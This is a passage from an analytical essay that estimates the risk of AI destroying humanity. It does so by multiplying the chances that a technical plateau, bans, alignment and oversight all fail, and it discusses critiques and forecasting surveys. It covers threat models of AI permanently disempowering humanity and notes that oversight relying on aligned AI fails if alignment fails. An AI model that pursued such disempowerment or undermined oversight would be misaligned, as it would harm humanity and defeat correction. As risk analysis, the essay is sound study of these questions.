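These figures are illustrations, not estimates by Cappelen and colleagues. They reject the strong optimist's profile because they see serious difficulties for every story, and they think the risk is at least about 5 per cent. They never say how likely a technical plateau is. The low figures in the last two rows show what follows from them and are not evidence that a plateau is unlikely.

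A sixth character, the "hesitant pessimist", gives each story a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent. That implies a risk of between 32 and 81 per cent. (The preprint by Cappelen and colleagues puts the lower figure at 24 per cent, which is what five stories would produce.)

Svarc suggests judging the paper by whether its arguments make it unreasonable to be 90 per cent confident in any single story. For the technical plateau that would be a modest result, since it wouldn't rule out thinking a plateau is 85 per cent likely. Rejecting the strong optimist doesn't require even this result, because a person could be very confident of a plateau and doubtful about everything else.

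### The effect of one number

Let t be the chance of a technical plateau and f the chance that everything else fails if there is no such plateau. Then

risk = (1 − t) × f

The cultural plateau fan gives a ban a 30 per cent chance of working, alignment 20 per cent and oversight 10 per cent, so the chance that all three fail, f, is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. If the chance of a technical plateau, t, is 0.05, the risk is 48 per cent. Raising t to 0.9 cuts the risk to 5 per cent, although the other safeguards are no better.

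How much t matters depends on f. Each extra percentage point of t lowers the pessimist's risk estimate by about 0.7 points, but the moderate optimist's by only about 0.1. The chance of a plateau therefore makes the most difference to the estimates of people who expect little from bans, alignment or oversight.

When t is low, changing it hardly affects the risk. If the cultural plateau fan ruled out a technical plateau, their estimate of the risk would rise only from 48 to 50 per cent. Someone with the same f who gave a barrier a 9 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years, as in one of the per-century illustrations, would still put the risk at 46 per cent. But raising t from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the risk by a factor of ten. To bring the risk down to 5 per cent by changing t alone, the alignment fan would have to consider a technical plateau 79 per cent likely, and the pessimist 93 per cent.

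If weak AI could destroy humanity slowly, as Vredenburgh warns, t has to be the chance that AI stalls at a level too weak to do even that, which makes t smaller. The reasons for a high t may also affect f. Someone who thinks AI research is very hard may expect dangerous AI to arrive late, if at all, which would leave more time for safety research and might lower f.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider the two plateaus together. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that a scientific barrier or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the overall risk at or below 5 per cent, they must also be at least 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If they are only 50 per cent confident in the plateaus, they need 90 per cent confidence in the remaining safeguards.

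Even the 80 per cent figure reflects a strong view. To reach it, someone who gives a ban a 30 per cent chance would have to consider a technical plateau 71 per cent likely. A person who thinks the risk from AI is negligible therefore needs near-certainty about a plateau or a good deal of confidence in several safeguards at once, not just a general feeling that the technology will probably disappoint.

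### Can anyone put numbers on this?

In *What are the odds?*, the philosopher Marco Grossi (2025) doubts that the calculation can produce a meaningful figure. He separates risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or undefined. He illustrates the problem with survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving each of the four known stories an even chance produces a risk of 6.25 per cent. Adding an "other stories" category, also with an even chance, halves this to about 3.1 per cent. If that category turned out to contain four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk would be 0.39 per cent, a sixteenth of the original estimate, only because the list of stories had grown.

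Grossi concludes that there is no sensible number, or even range, for the unknown stories, and so probably none for the overall risk. He also points out that many methods of oversight would use aligned AI to watch other AI, so they fail if alignment fails. If that halves the chance that oversight works, the estimated risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent.

Grossi is right that a precise figure would be spurious, but the formula can still help identify inconsistent beliefs. Anyone who considers the danger negligible because AI will plateau must assume that t is close to 1, whatever f is. Grossi's own historical examples make such confidence look unwise, because in each case people failed to foresee how much a technology would do. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephony.

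Dung objects more narrowly that a list of survival stories will probably leave some out, so the result is at best an upper bound on the risk. Adding a category for everything else doesn't solve this, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't considered. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their estimate to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons the friend might not come, and if the friend stays away, the reason will usually be on your list.

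The comparison is slightly too favorable, since people have plenty of experience with parties and none with surviving advanced AI. The upper bound also holds only if the estimates for the listed stories are correct. Someone who overestimates t will get a risk that is too low, no matter how many stories they have forgotten.

### Dung's argument from the other direction

Dung recommends combining survival stories with arguments that start from ways AI could destroy humanity. Those arguments tend to leave out some of the ways things could go wrong, so they give a lower bound on the risk. He published one in 2024, concluding that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Its first premise is that people will be able to build AI capable of this by 2100, which is incompatible with a technical plateau.

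His defence of the premise goes roughly as follows:

1. AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent. It would be enough to surpass people in some areas that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking.
2. Larger language models had improved at virtually every interesting ability, and nobody had identified an important one that failed to improve with scale.
3. GPT-4 seemed closer to human-level reasoning than to GPT-1, so it would be a coincidence if progress stopped in the small gap that remained.
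4. The compute available for training could grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100.
5. If scaling failed, researchers would still have more time before 2100 than the field had existed so far.

Dung calls this case tentative and accepts that a nuclear war or economic collapse could make the premise false. The third step is weak because nobody has a scale for comparing the two gaps. But it contains a good point that has become stronger since 2024. Every new model that improves on the last leaves less room for a ceiling below the dangerous level.

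His premise also has a deadline of 2100, so a stall that ended in 2101 would make it false without being a technical plateau, which has to be permanent. But if people will be able to build such AI by 2100, there is no technical plateau, so anyone who gives the premise a 70 per cent chance can't consistently set t above 30 per cent. With the cultural plateau fan's doubts about the other safeguards, the risk would then be at least 35 per cent.

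### What forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 per cent date at 2060.

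These dates are unreliable. When the researchers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50 per cent date moved to 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

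The method also cannot record the answer "never". Some respondents had to name the year by which they would be 90 per cent confident, and a person who sees a 20 per cent chance that it will never happen cannot honestly name one. Others gave their probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues then fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that always climbs towards 100 per cent. If someone answered 60 per cent for 50 years ahead because they believed in a permanent barrier, the curve would count the other 40 per cent as a chance of later arrival.

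More recent forecasts give earlier dates. In a 2025 forecasting exercise that used a similar definition, half the participants expected such machines by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Many participants were junior AI professionals worried about catastrophe, so they may not represent the field. However, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that their combined forecasts for 2025 benchmark scores were about right.

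Leaders at Google DeepMind expect human-level AI sooner still. Co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, reports Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In November 2026 his fellow co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both men have an interest in the technology's success, but the recent record of AI predictions is a good reason to take short forecasts more seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Expert forecasters of world events had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also expected it to be too slow. Company leaders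 were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months.

### Forecasts that include a stall

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows down, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, judged that the evidence could not rule out any of them, and assigned no probabilities. In the stall scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person four hours. Models had passed that level before the paper came out in February 2026 and have gone much further since.

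AI can no longer stall at its 2025 level, but it could still stall at a higher one. Hobbs and colleagues mention rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. The stall they describe could also come from falling investment, public caution or government policy rather than technical limits. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a slowdown called "Slow Burn", but it too looks no further than 2030.

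Readers can easily mistake scenario results for probabilities. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts, originally reported that the average expert saw a 28 per cent chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest match, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the report's wording after critics objected.

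The most sceptical forecast comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 and multiplied their conditional probabilities:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
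| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, but they defend their choice of steps. Their cost estimate lowers the result most. For that estimate, they assume that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities.

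Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also set a much higher bar than AI would have to clear to threaten humanity. They require AI that does nearly all valuable work for no more than human workers cost and is already in wide use. A superhuman system that was very expensive to run wouldn't count, but it could still threaten humanity. As they point out, a weapon capable of wiping out humanity needs designing only once, so the cost hardly matters. The last five steps of their forecast have nothing to do with scientific barriers. The step closest to the technical plateau is whether researchers will find the algorithms, and these sceptics put the chance of success within twenty years at 60 per cent. They also think AGI is likely, and much more likely to arrive after 2043 than before.

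### "Later" and "never"

A forecast that AI will reach some level by a given date doesn't separate the chance that it gets there later from the chance that it never does. Legg's 65 per cent leaves 35 per cent for the two combined, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leave 99.6 per cent. If the forecast concerns AI powerful enough to be dangerous, t can't be larger than this combined chance, but the forecast doesn't show how much of it is "never".

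Suppose two researchers both give dangerous AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047. If it hasn't arrived by then, the first is sure it will arrive by 2100, and the second thinks it never will. They would give the same answer to a survey question about 2047, but t is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Using the cultural plateau fan's value of f, the first would estimate the risk at 50 per cent and the second at 25 per cent.

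Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted doubted that AI would match people even within several decades, which comes closer to addressing whether a plateau would be permanent. To estimate t, though, researchers would have to ask survey respondents how likely it is that AI never becomes able to threaten humanity, however long research continues.
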